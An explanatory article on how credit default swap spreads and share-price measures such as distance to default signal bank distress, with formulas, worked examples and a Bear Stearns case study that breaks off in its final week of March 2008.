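# Market-implied default signals and their record before bank failures

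## Credit default swaps and what their prices say about a bank

A market-implied default signal is an estimate of how likely a borrower is to default, based on the market prices of its debt, its shares or insurance against its default. Supervisors and investors watch these signals for banks because prices change daily, while banks typically publish accounts quarterly. The best-known signal is the spread on a credit default swap, a contract that insures against a named borrower's default. Others are based on the bank's share price. The signals drew wide attention in the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and again when several banks failed in March 2023. Some economists now look for signs of risk from artificial intelligence in interest rates and company credit.

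### Insolvency, illiquidity and default

A bank borrows from depositors and bondholders and lends out most of the money. The table shows a small invented bank twice, once as it appears in its accounts and once with its loans valued at the prices they would sell for today.

| | In the accounts | At market value |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | 10 |
| Loans to customers | 90 | 80 |
| Owed to depositors | 70 | 70 |
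| Owed to bondholders | 22 | 22 |
| Left for shareholders | 8 | −2 |

The bank is solvent in its accounts, where its assets exceed its debts by 8, but insolvent by 2 at market value. The two can differ because accounting rules let a bank record loans at roughly the amount lent, minus a provision for the losses its managers expect, if it intends to keep them. If managers are slow to raise the provision, or if rising interest rates reduce the resale value of old low-rate loans, the bank's true position worsens while its published position stays the same. The bank then has a hidden insolvency that its quarterly figures may not reveal.

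Illiquidity is a shortage of cash. If depositors ask for 15 in one morning, a bank with 10 in cash cannot pay them, even if its loans are worth 90. It must borrow against the loans or sell some fast, and selling at poor prices can make a solvent bank insolvent. An insolvent bank can still pay every bill for months if its depositors leave their money in. Default is a legal event, such as a missed payment or a bankruptcy filing, and it may come long after the bank's assets have fallen below its debts, or never.

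Bondholders care about the market value of a bank's assets but cannot observe it. *Term Structures of Credit Spreads with Incomplete Accounting Information* (Duffie and Lando, 2001) models investors in this position. They receive periodic accounting reports that contain random error, and they can see that the firm has not yet closed. From this information they estimate the probability of each possible level of assets, and from that the chance of default over any future period. On this view, a credit spread contains a running estimate of the value of the firm's assets.

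### The contract

A credit default swap (CDS) is a private contract in which the buyer pays a regular premium and the seller compensates the buyer if a third party, the reference entity, has a credit event before the contract expires. The CDS spread is the yearly premium as a share of the amount insured, and dealers quote it in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

*Valuing Credit Default Swaps I* (Hull and White, 2000) gives an example with $100 million of insured debt, a five-year term and a spread of 90 basis points. The buyer pays $900,000 a year. If no credit event occurs, the buyer pays $4.5 million over the five years and receives nothing. If a credit event occurs halfway through the fourth year and the borrower's bonds then trade at $35 per $100 of face value, the recovery rate is 35% and the seller pays the missing $65 million. By then the buyer has paid three annual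 premiums and owes about $450,000 for the half-year, a total of about $3.15 million. Under some contracts, the buyer instead hands over the bonds and collects their full face value, which gives the same net payoff of $65 million.

The buyer need not own any of the bonds, so anyone who expects trouble at a bank can act on that view. *Credit Default Swaps as Indicators of Bank Financial Distress* (Avino, Conlon and Cotter) reports that the amounts insured rose from $6.4 trillion in 2004 to $58.2 trillion in 2007, then fell to about $25 trillion by the end of 2012. Contracts vary in length, and the five-year contract is the most liquid, according to *Uncovering the mesoscale structure of the credit default swap market* (Anagnostou, Squartini and colleagues, 2020). It supplies most of the figures that researchers and newspapers cite. Those figures usually come from quotes that dealers send to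 a data firm, which combines them into one spread per day. On a quiet day, few or no trades may have taken place at the quoted prices.

### How a bank can end without a payout

*Measuring default risk premia from default swap rates and EDFs* (Berndt, Douglas and colleagues, 2005) lists the usual credit events: bankruptcy, a material failure to pay, and a restructuring of debt on terms that hurt creditors. Large banks often fail without any of these events, because governments dislike putting them through ordinary bankruptcy and instead inject capital, nationalise them or press a stronger bank to buy them. If the new owner takes on the old debts, the bondholders keep receiving their interest, and the seller of protection on those bonds owes nothing.

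Two European rescues showed that the contract's older wording fitted such cases badly. When the Dutch state nationalised SNS Bank in 2013, it expropriated the subordinated bonds, which rank behind ordinary ("senior") bonds for repayment, without compensating their holders. According to Markit's *ISDA 2014 CDS definitions*, the industry committee that rules on credit events eventually declared one after much legal argument. No subordinated bonds were left to set the payout, so the auction used senior bonds, which had kept much of their value. Buyers who had insured subordinated debt therefore received far less than the full amount, even though holders of that debt had lost everything.

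The Portuguese government split Banco Espirito Santo in August 2014. The senior debt went to a new "good" bank and the subordinated debt stayed in the bad one, but all the swaps moved to the good bank. Swaps on the subordinated debt therefore referred to a bank that had no such debt. Their spreads fell sharply, Markit notes, while the subordinated bonds themselves lost value. Anyone who read the spread as a measure of the bank's health would have wrongly concluded that Banco Espirito Santo was recovering.

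The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the trade body that writes the standard contract, responded in 2014 by adding a credit event called Governmental Intervention. It is triggered when a public authority expropriates a bank's debt or writes it down. It applies to banks outside the United States (law firm Ropes & Gray, *New credit default swap terms to be implemented in September 2014*, 2014).

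Even under the new wording, a bank can disappear without the swaps paying out. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged the sale of Credit Suisse to UBS. The Swiss regulator FINMA (2023) ordered Credit Suisse to write its Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, a high-risk class designed to absorb losses, down to zero, but left its Tier 2 bonds untouched. An investor asked the industry committee whether this was a Governmental Intervention. All eleven members, eight dealer banks and three investment firms, voted no, according to the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* (2023). Swissinfo's *CDS panel* reported that the write-down did not count because the AT1 bonds ranked below the subordinated bonds that the swaps insured. On 22 May the committee also rejected a second request, based on the claim that the bank had gone bankrupt as the contract defines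 it. Mion (2023) points out in *Continuation and end of Credit Default Swaps on Credit Suisse* that this definition excludes mergers.

A CDS price reflects the chance of a credit event, which can be much lower than the chance that the bank will lose its independence. Researchers testing whether spreads predict failure therefore have to define failure separately. Avino and colleagues count a bank as failed if the state nationalised it or put capital into it, and by that definition 31 of their 60 American and European banks failed between 2005 and 2012.

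### From spread to probability

We can derive a default probability from a spread by finding the premium at which neither buyer nor seller expects to profit. Let s be the spread, R the recovery rate, and h the hazard rate, which is the probability of default per year given that the bank has survived so far. Suppose a contract insures $1, and consider a short period dt that begins before the bank has defaulted.

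- The buyer pays s × dt.
- A default occurs with probability h × dt, and the seller then pays 1 − R.
- The two sides break even if s × dt = h × dt × (1 − R).

Dividing by dt gives

spread = hazard rate × (1 − recovery rate).

If h and R stay constant, the same balance holds in every later period, so discounting future payments does not change it.

To get a probability over several years, start from survival. The bank survives one short stretch with probability 1 − h × dt. Multiplying that figure by itself for every stretch in T years gives a survival probability of exp(−h × T), and so

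probability of default within T years = 1 − exp(−h × T).

A spread of 300 basis points, or 3% a year, and a recovery rate of 40% imply a hazard rate of 0.03 / 0.60 = 0.05, or 5% a year. The implied probability of default is 1 − exp(−0.25), or about 22%, over five years and just under 5% over one year.

The shortcut is accurate enough for most purposes. Hull and White apply the full method to an invented borrower whose default risk varies from year to year, with the buyer paying every six months. Using yearly default probabilities that add up to 13.15% and a 30% recovery, they get a five-year spread of 194.4 basis points. Putting the same spread and recovery into the shortcut gives a default probability of 12.96%.

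The recovery rate is a much larger source of error. It is the only input that nobody can observe in the market before a default, and different assumptions about it give very different default probabilities for the same spread of 300 basis points.

| Assumed recovery rate | Hazard rate per year | Default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 13.9% |
| 20% | 3.75% | 17.1% |
| 40% | 5.0% | 22.1% |
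| 60% | 7.5% | 31.3% |
| 80% | 15.0% | 52.8% |

For a given premium, the implied probability of default rises with the assumed recovery rate, because a seller who expects to lose less in each default must expect more defaults to justify the premium. Analysts commonly assume a recovery rate of 40%. In Moody's figures for 1920–1999, which Hull and White reproduce, the average recovery on senior unsecured bonds was 48.84% of face value, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across bonds. Raising the assumed rate from one standard deviation below that average to one above it would raise the five-year probability in the example from about 18% to about 44%.

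Trading does little to correct a wrong assumption about recovery. A dealer who prices a swap from the bank's bonds and assumes too high a recovery will overestimate the probability of default but underestimate the payout, and the two errors largely cancel. Hull and White find that the swap's price barely changes for assumed recoveries between 0% and 50%. So traders can agree closely on the spread even if they hold quite different views of how likely default is.

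### Why the result is not a forecast

The derivation set the premium equal to the expected payout. Real sellers charge more than that for bearing the risk, because defaults cluster in bad times, when losses hurt most. The formula has no term for this extra charge, so the charge shows up as a higher probability of default. The result is a risk-neutral probability, the one that would explain the price if investors demanded no reward for risk.

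Berndt and colleagues measured the difference for 69 American companies in broadcasting, healthcare, and oil and gas. They compared CDS spreads with Moody's expected default frequencies, which estimate real-world default probability from share prices and past default rates. Risk-neutral hazard rates were on average roughly double the real-world ones. If that ratio held in the example above, the hazard rate would drop from 5% to 2.5% and the five-year probability from 22% to about 12%.

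But the ratio is not constant, and it was much higher for sounder firms. Hull, Predescu and White, in *Bond prices, default probabilities and risk premiums*, find that the default probability implied by the price of a seven-year A-rated bond is almost ten times the historical rate. The ratio also changes over time. For firms with the same estimated default probability, Berndt and colleagues found that spreads in late 2003 were about half their peak in the third quarter of 2002. None of their firms were banks, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the mechanism does, so a bank's spread can double while its real chance of default stays the same.

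Trading conditions also affect the spread. A dealer who doubts that he can pass a contract on will quote a wider margin, and in a thin market this may look like bad news about the bank. Market participants told Berndt and colleagues that trading conditions affect CDS spreads less than bond yields, which is one reason to prefer CDS spreads.

The seller's own credit risk has the opposite effect on the spread. The pricing method above assumes that the seller will be able to pay, but protection on one bank often comes from another bank, and in a general crisis both may be in trouble. A buyer will pay less for insurance that could fail when it is needed, so the spread may understate the danger when it is greatest.

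For large banks the biggest distortion is probably expected state support. Suppose that a bank becomes insolvent with hazard rate i, and that the state then declines to rescue its creditors with probability n. The seller pays only if both things happen, and the approximation becomes

spread = i × n × (1 − recovery rate).

In the running example, the hazard rate of 5% was the product i × n. If investors expect the state to step in half the time, the hazard rate of insolvency itself is 10%, twice what the simple formula gives. If investors lose faith in rescues, the spread rises even though the bank is no weaker. This seems to have happened after 2008. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) estimates that, for a given risk of insolvency, the largest American banks came to pay roughly 170% more for wholesale debt as the perceived chance of a bailout fell. The ANU College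 of Business and Economics, where two of the three researchers work, summarises the finding as a more than doubling of the likelihood that an insolvent bank of this class gets no rescue. The low spreads before the crisis may therefore have reflected faith in governments as much as faith in banks, and a spread from 2006 is not directly comparable with one from 2022.

### The shape of the curve

Dealers quote spreads for protection on the same bank over different periods, such as one, five and ten years, and plotting the spreads against these periods gives a curve. For a sound bank the curve normally slopes upward, because the bank is unlikely to fail in the coming months but could weaken considerably over ten years.

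An inverted curve, in which short-dated protection costs more per year than long-dated protection, means traders see the danger as close. Suppose they expect a hazard rate of 20% for the next twelve months and 3% a year after that, with 40% recovery. One-year protection then costs 1,200 basis points a year. Five-year protection costs only about 410, ignoring discounting, because it averages the first year with four safer ones, weighted by the chance that the bank survives to each. The five-year spread that newspapers quote would badly understate the near-term risk.

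Short-dated spreads are also relevant to hidden insolvency. In Duffie and Lando's model, a firm whose assets everyone can see has a spread close to zero on very short debt, however risky the firm is, because investors would notice its assets falling towards the point of default. If the accounts are noisy, the firm might already be near that point without investors knowing, so they demand a higher spread even on debt that falls due very soon. A jump in short-dated spreads may therefore mean that investors have stopped trusting the published figures.

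MSCI's *A Lehman Moment for European Banks?* (2022) used the curve to assess Credit Suisse's default risk. At an assumed 40% recovery rate, the bank's spreads in October 2022 implied a default probability of 23% over five years and about 2% over six months. A constant hazard rate would have put the six-month figure at about 2.6%, so the spreads implied somewhat more risk in the later years. MSCI contrasted this with 2008, when curves had inverted across the banking sector, and concluded that prices did not point to imminent default.

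### A test for the cases

Many things influence a spread, so a rise found in hindsight in the months before a bank failed may not have been a warning. A fairer test establishes, for each bank, when the signal first crossed a stated threshold, how long before the failure that was, and whether the signal stood out from the same signal at banks that survived.

The threshold has to be explicit, because in hindsight one can always find a level that the failed bank crossed and its peers did not. It can be a spread, such as 300 basis points, an inversion of the curve, or, for equity-based measures, a fall below some distance to default. The lead time is the time from the first crossing to the failure. Failure here means the day the bank filed for bankruptcy, a supervisor closed it, or the authorities arranged its rescue or sale, whether or not any swap paid out. A lead time of two days would help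 hardly anyone, whereas six months would give a supervisor time to demand new capital or a depositor time to withdraw money quietly.

Comparing failed banks with survivors does the most to remove these distortions. A higher price of risk, thinner trading or a loss of faith in rescues tends to raise the spreads of all large banks at once. Avino and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the change in a broad CDS index from the change in each bank's spread. Studies that cover many banks go further and count how often a signal flags banks that then survive. If every large bank's spread triples in the same month, the move may be very informative about the banking system, but it gives no reason to single out any one bank.

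## Distance to default: reading a bank's solvency from its share price

Share prices give a second daily estimate of a bank's condition, and they are available for many more firms than credit default swaps are. Moody's Analytics' *CreditEdge Training* (2019) advertises daily default estimates for more than 38,000 listed companies and other public entities, but swap data for only about 1,800. But a share price reflects what investors expect to be left for shareholders after the debts are paid, whereas solvency depends on the value of the assets. The economist Robert Merton linked the two in a 1974 paper, *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt*.

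### Shares as a call option

In Merton's model, a firm's shares pay the same as a call option on its assets, which is the right to buy them at a fixed price on a later date. The model assumes that the firm's debts all fall due on one day, and the fixed price is the amount owed. If the assets are worth more than the debts on that day, the shareholders pay the creditors and keep the rest. If the assets are worth less, the shareholders hand over the firm and lose nothing further, because their liability is limited. With debts of 100, for example, assets of 110 leave the shareholders 10, while assets of 95 or 50 leave them nothing.

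Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published a formula for the price of a call option in 1973. Let V be the value of the assets today, D the debts due in T years, r the risk-free interest rate and σV the yearly volatility of the assets. If the firm pays no dividends, the total value of its shares, E, is

E = V × N(d1) − D × exp(−rT) × N(d2)

where

d1 = [ln(V/D) + (r + σV²/2) × T] / (σV × √T)

d2 = d1 − σV × √T

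and N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

An analyst can observe E but neither V nor σV, and one equation cannot determine two unknowns. The second equation comes from the volatility of the shares, σE:

σE = (V/E) × N(d1) × σV.

N(d1) is roughly the change in the value of the shares when the value of the assets changes by 1. Multiplying it by V/E gives the percentage change in the shares for a 1% change in the assets. V/E is large for a bank, so a small percentage change in the assets causes a large percentage change in the shares.

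Suppose a bank's shares are worth 5.98 in total and have a volatility of 34.7%. The bank owes 100, due in one year, and the risk-free rate is 2%. We can solve the two equations as follows.

- Treat the debt as safe for a first guess. It is then worth 100 × exp(−0.02) = 98.02 today, so the assets are worth about 104.
- Set N(d1) close to 1. The second equation then gives an asset volatility of 34.7% × 5.98/104, or about 2%.
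- Put both values into the first equation. The result is a share value of 5.98, which matches the market, so the search can stop.

For a bank closer to default the first guess misses, and a computer adjusts V and σV until both equations hold.

Share volatility is the input that needs the most judgement, because the formula requires volatility over the coming period and only past volatility is known. Nagel and Purnanandam (2019), in *Bank Risk Dynamics and Distance to Default*, calculate volatility from a year of daily share returns and then adjust it towards a long-run average. In their data on American banks, the best forecast of next year's volatility is about 12 percentage points plus 0.64 times last year's.

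### The distance, and the effect of a calm market

Distance to default is the number of standard deviations by which the firm's asset value lies above the level at which it would default. If the assets are expected to grow at a yearly rate μ, called the drift,

distance to default = [ln(V/D) + (μ − σV²/2) × T] / (σV × √T).

The formula subtracts σV²/2 because volatility reduces typical compound growth below the average growth rate. If asset returns are normally distributed, the probability of default is N(−distance). This is a real-world probability when μ is the expected growth rate, and a risk-neutral one when the risk-free rate replaces μ.

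With a drift of 2%, the calculation for the bank above starts with the logarithm of 104/100, which is 0.0392. Adding 0.0198 for growth gives 0.0590. Dividing by the volatility of 0.02 gives a distance of about 2.95, which corresponds on the normal curve to a default probability of about 0.2% within the year. If the asset volatility is 4%, the distance falls to about 1.46 and the probability rises to about 7%. The table adds a third bank, whose share price has moved unusually little. All three banks have assets of 104 and debts of 100.

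| Share volatility | Total value of shares | Asset volatility | Distance to default | Default within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 5.98 | 1% | 5.92 | about 1 in 600 million |
| 35% | 5.98 | 2% | 2.95 | 0.2% |
| 64% | 6.10 | 4% | 1.46 | 7% |

If the assets of any of the three banks lost just under 4% of their value, they would be worth only as much as its debts. The banks' shares also have almost the same market value. The difference in measured risk comes entirely from how much their share prices have moved.

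If a bank's assets really are that steady, its greater distance to default is justified. But low volatility over one year may only mean that nothing went wrong that year. Nagel and Purnanandam's forecasting rule would raise a share volatility of 17% to about 23%, and the default probability would still be only about 1 in 330,000. A highly leveraged bank in a calm market therefore looks extremely safe under this method, whether or not the calm will last.

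Distances from different studies are not always comparable. *Distress in the Financial Sector and Economic Activity* (Carlson, King and Lewis, Federal Reserve working paper, 2008) leaves out the growth term and divides the cushion, as a share of assets, by asset volatility. That gives 1.92 for the bank in the middle row.

### How Moody's turns distance into a default probability

The figure of 1 in 600 million is too low to take literally, because asset values sometimes fall much further than a normal curve allows. Firms with large distances therefore default more often than the formula implies. The company KMV replaced the normal curve with data on actual defaults to produce the expected default frequency (EDF). Kealhofer, McQuown and Vasicek founded KMV, and Moody's bought it in 2002, according to the online textbook chapter *Structural Models*.

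Moody's follows Merton's model in its first steps. It estimates the value and volatility of a firm's assets from its share price, then uses the liabilities on the balance sheet to set a default point, the asset value below which it expects the firm to default. It calculates the distance to default from these three numbers and looks up how often firms at that distance defaulted in the past, using a database that in 2019 held more than 11,700 defaults since 1973. In a hypothetical example, if 40 of 8,000 past cases with a distance near 3 had defaulted within a year, the expected default frequency (EDF) would be 0.5%, whereas a normal curve would give 0.1%. The EDF is a real-world probability because it is based on counts of actual defaults.

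Financial firms have their own conversion table. Their EDFs range from 0.01% to 35%, while those of other companies can reach 50%. The quiet bank in the example therefore couldn't have an EDF below 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. The financial table is probably based on little evidence for large banks, because governments often step in before a legal default.

It takes many years to check whether such estimates are too high or too low. Dwyer (2009), in *The Role of the "PD" in Today's Banking System*, considers 1,000 borrowers that each have a 1% chance of default and tend to get into trouble together. In most years fewer than ten default, and in a few bad years far more do. Estimates from a correct model will therefore look too high most of the time, so a run of years with few defaults is weak evidence that a model's estimates really are too high.

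### Where a bank's default point lies

KMV's usual default point is short-term debt plus half of long-term debt, because much of the long-term debt will not fall due within the year and so cannot cause a missed payment. This works less well for a bank, because most of its creditors can withdraw their money at short notice. Nagel and Purnanandam argue that if long-term debt makes a bank insolvent, its depositors and short-term lenders will probably refuse to renew their funding, so the long-term debt matters at once. They count all of a bank's debt, including deposits.

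The choice of default point can decide the result. The small bank in the earlier example owes 70 to depositors and 22 to bondholders, and its assets would sell for 90, so it is already insolvent by 2. If all the bonds are long-term, KMV's rule puts the default point at 70 + 11 = 81. With drift and asset volatility both at 2%, the distance to default is then about 6.3, an excellent result that would hide the insolvency. Counting all 92 of debt gives a distance of about −0.1 and a default probability of about 54%.

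Even total debt may be too low a threshold, because supervisors can close a bank while it still has some capital. Carlson and colleagues mention a variant for this case, "distance to capital", which Chan-Lau and Sy proposed in 2007. If supervisors would close the bank with assets of 104 as soon as its assets fell below 102, its distance drops from 2.95 to 1.96 and the probability of closure is about 2.5%, compared with 0.2% for default.

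### Loans have a ceiling on what they can pay

Moving the default point does not fix a deeper problem. Merton assumed that the value of a firm's assets can rise without limit and that its volatility stays constant. Those assumptions may be adequate for a manufacturer, but most of a bank's assets are loans, which can at best be repaid in full. Nagel and Purnanandam built a model of a bank based on this limit.

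In the paper's simplest case, all borrowers are identical and owe the bank 80, and the bank owes its creditors 60. (These amounts are 100 times those in the paper.) When the loans fall due, each party receives the following.

| Value of borrowers' assets | Paid to the bank | Paid to the bank's creditors | Left for its shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 100 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 80 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
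| 70 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A fall in the borrowers' assets from 150 to 100 costs the bank nothing, but a fall from 80 to 60 wipes out its shareholders. When borrowers are rich, the values of the loans and the bank's shares hardly move. The bank's asset volatility rises as borrowers weaken, because each further loss then falls on the bank. An analyst using Merton's equations while borrowers are rich would infer a low volatility and assume that it stays low until default, so the resulting distance to default can greatly understate how quickly the bank could reach default.

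Their full model adds many different borrowers and loans that mature at different dates, which smooths the sharp corners in the table. It also introduces a second reason for underestimating risk. In a housing boom, rising prices give existing borrowers a thicker cushion, but the extra cushion lasts only until they repay and the bank lends the money to new borrowers at the usual ratio of loan to collateral, 66% in the model. In a version without this turnover, with the same share value and volatility, the default probability in good times was about half to two-thirds of the figure from the full model.

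Nagel and Purnanandam measured the error by simulating banks from their own model, so that they knew the true risk. They then estimated that risk from the simulated share values and volatilities, as a user of Merton's model would. The probabilities below are risk-neutral and cover five years.

| | Borrowers' assets high | No shock | Borrowers' assets low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's shares as a share of its assets, both at market value | 16% | 12% | 7% |
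| True default probability | 11% | 23% | 49% |
| Estimate from Merton's model | 1% | 13% | 57% |
| True credit spread (basis points) | 19 | 50 | 139 |
| Spread from Merton's model (basis points) | 0 | 12 | 150 |

The standard method misses most of the risk when borrowers are strong and slightly overstates it when they are weak. Its spreads are less accurate than its default probabilities because it also overestimates how much creditors would recover. Recoveries are high in both models because default happens as soon as assets fall below debts. A spread of 50 basis points with a 23% default probability, for example, implies a recovery of about 90%. These probabilities are therefore not comparable with those that analysts derive from swap spreads by assuming a 40% recovery.

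The error in Merton's model comes from assuming that today's volatility will persist, so better information about the bank would not fix it. Nagel and Purnanandam gave the model the correct current asset value and volatility, which a diligent bank examiner might obtain, and in good times its estimates were still almost as far off.

### The estimates for real banks

Nagel and Purnanandam applied both models to listed American banks from 1987 to 2016. The average five-year default probability was 14% on Merton's model and 25% on theirs. The gap was widest shortly before the crisis, when early signs would have been most useful to a supervisor. For 2006, Merton's model gave the average bank a default probability of roughly 5% and a spread of about 5 basis points, while their model gave three times the probability and a spread of close to 40 basis points. The estimates converged once the crisis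 had begun, and for part of 2008–2010 Merton's was higher.

They also checked a prediction that does not depend on who defaulted, because a higher estimate before a crisis is not necessarily a better one. They fitted both models to mid-2006, when the average bank's share volatility was about 25%, and then applied the later fall in American house prices. Merton's model predicted that volatility would rise by 8 to 9 percentage points and theirs predicted 14 to 15, but the actual rise was larger than either. When they assumed a 40% fall in borrowers' assets by mid-2009, their model came much closer to the actual path, though they chose that figure knowing how deep the crisis had been.

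Underestimates of this kind can affect policy. In the simulation without a shock, an even chance that the state will rescue a bank's creditors is worth about 1% of the bank's loans, and Merton's model would give about a fifth of that. Nagel and Purnanandam note that before the crisis the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation charged a number of American banks almost nothing to insure their deposits. Merton's model would have seemed to justify such low charges.

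The nature of a loan determines the direction of the correction, but its size depends on assumptions. Nagel and Purnanandam set the volatility of borrowers' assets at 20%, based on commercial mortgages. *Real time risk dynamics in the financial sector* (Corvino, Maglione and Palazzo, 2026) estimates a closely related model from daily share prices and CDS spreads and finds an average of about 60%. But its sample of American financial firms includes insurers and brokers, and the average firm's estimated debts are only 45% of its assets, far less than at an ordinary bank. The right figure for banks therefore remains uncertain. Nagel and Purnanandam's model also leaves out runs, interest-rate risk and state guarantees, so it would not by itself detect trouble at a bank whose loans are sound but whose old low-rate bonds have lost value.

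### Ranking banks

The standard measure can be useful even if the level of its default probabilities is in doubt. Carlson and colleagues calculated it for the 25 largest American financial institutions in each quarter from 1973 to 2007. They questioned whether Merton's approach could give accurate default probabilities for such highly leveraged firms, but found that the measure's rises and falls matched known periods of trouble, both for the sector and for individual firms. An error in level that affects all the readings alike matters little when comparing similar banks on the same day, or one bank with itself a few months earlier.

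The ranking can still go wrong when banks differ in how much they borrow. In Nagel and Purnanandam's simulations, two banks with the same score on Merton's model could have quite different true risks, and the model understated risk more for the more leveraged bank. Moody's conversion table cannot correct this, because it assigns the same EDF to banks of the same type with the same distance to default. In tests on American banks, both models helped predict trouble, and the modified one predicted it better.

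### The market capitalization ratio

The market capitalization ratio is a much simpler measure that needs no option formula. It is the market value of a bank's shares (price times number of shares) divided by its assets, which usually come from the latest accounts. For the bank with assets of 104, the ratio is 5.98/104, or about 5.8%. An ordinary capital ratio takes the value of the shareholders' stake from the accounts, whereas the market ratio uses investors' estimate of it, updated daily.

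Some versions divide by debts instead of assets, which makes little difference for a bank. In one test, Nagel and Purnanandam use this version and count a bank as distressed if the ratio fell below 5% in 2008–09. They take the threshold from a 2011 paper by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, who found that banks below it were much more likely to get into trouble in the crisis.

The ratio does not include volatility, so a calm market cannot inflate it by lowering volatility, as it does distance to default. For the same reason, the ratio does not reflect the difference in risk between short-term government bills and loans to property developers.

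### What else a share price contains

Both measures assume that share prices reflect the assets a bank owns today, but investors also pay for future profits. Moody's Analytics describes a firm's asset value as the market's assessment of the present value of its future cash flows. For a bank, these include earnings from fees and from deposits on which it pays little interest. If the small bank that is insolvent by 2 also has a deposit business worth 5, its shares could have a total market value of 3. The deposit business keeps its value while depositors stay, but can lose it within days if they leave. Conversely, a sound bank with poor prospects may have a low share price without being close to default.

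Limited liability also keeps the share price above zero. Suppose a bank has assets of 97 and owes 100 in a year, a debt worth about 98 today if it were certain to be paid. The bank is insolvent by about 1, yet with an asset volatility of 4% Merton's formula values its shares at about 1.1, because the assets may recover before the debt falls due. A positive share price therefore does not prove that a bank is solvent. At a volatility of 8% the shares are worth about 2.6. Because this extra risk raises the value of the shares at the creditors' expense, a rise in a weak bank's share price is not always good news for its creditors.

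Expected state support affects shares less directly than it affects CDS spreads, because a rescue mainly protects creditors and often leaves shareholders with little. But creditors who expect a rescue will lend to the bank at lower rates, which raises its profits and so its share price. If investors come to expect a rescue in which the state takes most of the ownership, the shares can collapse while the CDS spread falls.

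## Bear Stearns, March 2008

Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five large American investment banks. It had no depositors, and by 2008 it borrowed mainly through repos, which are loans backed by securities and often last only one night. A worried lender can decline to renew the loan the next morning. In the week of 10 March 2008, lenders and clients drained most of the firm's cash in four days, and JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it that weekend. By then its CDS spread had been unusually high for eight months.

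### The slow phase, June 2007 to early March 2008

In June 2007, two hedge funds that Bear managed collapsed after losses on mortgage securities. Bear put money into one of them to repay the fund's lenders. Naked Capitalism's *Bear Stearns Hedge Fund Fallout Continues* (2007) quotes a Banc of America analyst who considered this a problem for Bear's reputation rather than its capital.

*How the Subprime Crisis Went Global* (Eichengreen, Mody and colleagues, 2012) uses weekly averages of five-year CDS spreads for 45 large American and European banks and insurers. In the second week of July 2007, protection on Bear cost the most, at 55 basis points, compared with a median of 12. Part of the gap arose because Bear was an investment bank, and those usually had higher spreads than commercial banks. But Bear did not normally stand out among the five investment banks, whose median spreads from 2002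 to 2008 were all between 34 and 37 basis points. A spread of 55 basis points was still low, implying a default probability of about 4.5% over five years if the recovery rate is 40%.

The two funds filed for bankruptcy on 31 July. Three days later the rating agency Standard & Poor's gave Bear a negative outlook, and the firm's shares fell sharply despite a conference call meant to reassure investors. The official inquiry into the crisis, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, describes the following months in *March 2008*. Repo lenders asked for more collateral and higher interest. In October the fund manager Federated stopped lending to Bear without security, and State Street would make it only overnight repo loans. According to the inquiry's figures, which Crane Data reproduces, Bear took on nearly $1.6 billion of subprime assets from one of the failed funds and wrote down its mortgage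 holdings by $1.9 billion in November. It then reported its first quarterly loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised Bear, nevertheless concluded that the firm's pool of cash and easily sold assets was stable.

Bear's accounts made it look safer than it was. The firm sold assets at the end of each quarter and bought them back at the start of the next, which lowered its reported leverage. It also held mortgage assets that were hard to value and sell, and these alone exceeded its equity. Executives argued over whether to raise cash and cut the mortgage holdings, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Lost Opportunities Haunt Final Days of Bear Stearns* (2008).

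The SEC's *Bear Stearns Liquidity Pool Inspection* records that Bear's reported liquidity fell below $5 billion in January 2008. The firm traced the drop to an accounting error, but the SEC went back to requiring daily reports.

Cohan writes in *House of Cards* that the cost of insuring Bear's debt rose steadily from the summer of 2007 and faster in February 2008. On 14 February the Swiss bank UBS announced that it had written off $13.7 billion of American mortgage investments, which forced other holders to revalue similar securities. The hedge fund Peloton collapsed two weeks later. Bear was among the lenders that sold Peloton's securities at distressed prices, and it then had to consider those prices when valuing its own. On 5 March the fund manager Bennet Sedacca warned on a public website that credit default swaps on all brokers, "particularly Lehman and Bear Stearns", were "blowing out".

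Bear's clients were watching the spread too. The head of its prime brokerage, which held cash and securities for hedge funds, told the inquiry that calls from worried clients increased in early 2008, particularly as protection on Bear became more expensive. Some of those clients then moved their business elsewhere. The rising spread may therefore have helped cause the withdrawals as well as predict them.

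### The final week

In early March, SEC inspectors found "no significant issues" with Bear's liquidity. Samuel Molinaro, the finance chief, later testified that the firm had expected to report a first-quarter profit (HousingWire, *Former Bear Stearns staffers tell crisis panel rumors brought down firm*). The table lists the events of the following days beside a probability of bankruptcy that Taylor, Tzeng and Widdicks calculated from options on Bear's shares (*Bankruptcy probabilities inferred from option prices*, 2014).

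| Date | Option-implied probability of bankruptcy | The firm's position |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 7 March | below 2% | Goes into the weekend with about $18 billion in cash |
| Tuesday 11 March | 3% | Trading partners begin to avoid new contracts with Bear |
| Wednesday 12 March | 3% | SEC tells the Federal Reserve that Bear's capital is "fine" |
| Thursday 13 March | 5% | Cash is down to about $2 billion |
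| Friday 14 March | 11% | Emergency loan from the Federal Reserve; shares fall to about $30 |
| Monday 17 March | 27% | First trading day after the sale at $2 a share |

On Monday 10 March, Moody's downgraded securities issued by one of Bear's mortgage trusts, and some headlines implied that it had downgraded Bear itself. Vanity Fair (2008) reports that Bear's shares began to fall around 11 that morning amid rumours that the firm was short of cash. Repo lenders still renewed their loans that day.

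On Tuesday the Federal Reserve announced that it would lend investment banks up to $200 billion of government securities, but not for another two weeks. Many investors took this as a sign that Bear was in trouble. The same day Goldman Sachs declined to take Bear as its counterparty in a routine trade. Goldman reversed the decision the next morning, but news of the refusal had already spread. On Wednesday evening the fund managers Fidelity and Mellon warned that they might not renew some of their loans to Bear. By Thursday some lenders were refusing to lend to Bear even against US government bonds. Molinaro testified that the firm's credit spread widened dramatically during these days while its share price fell.

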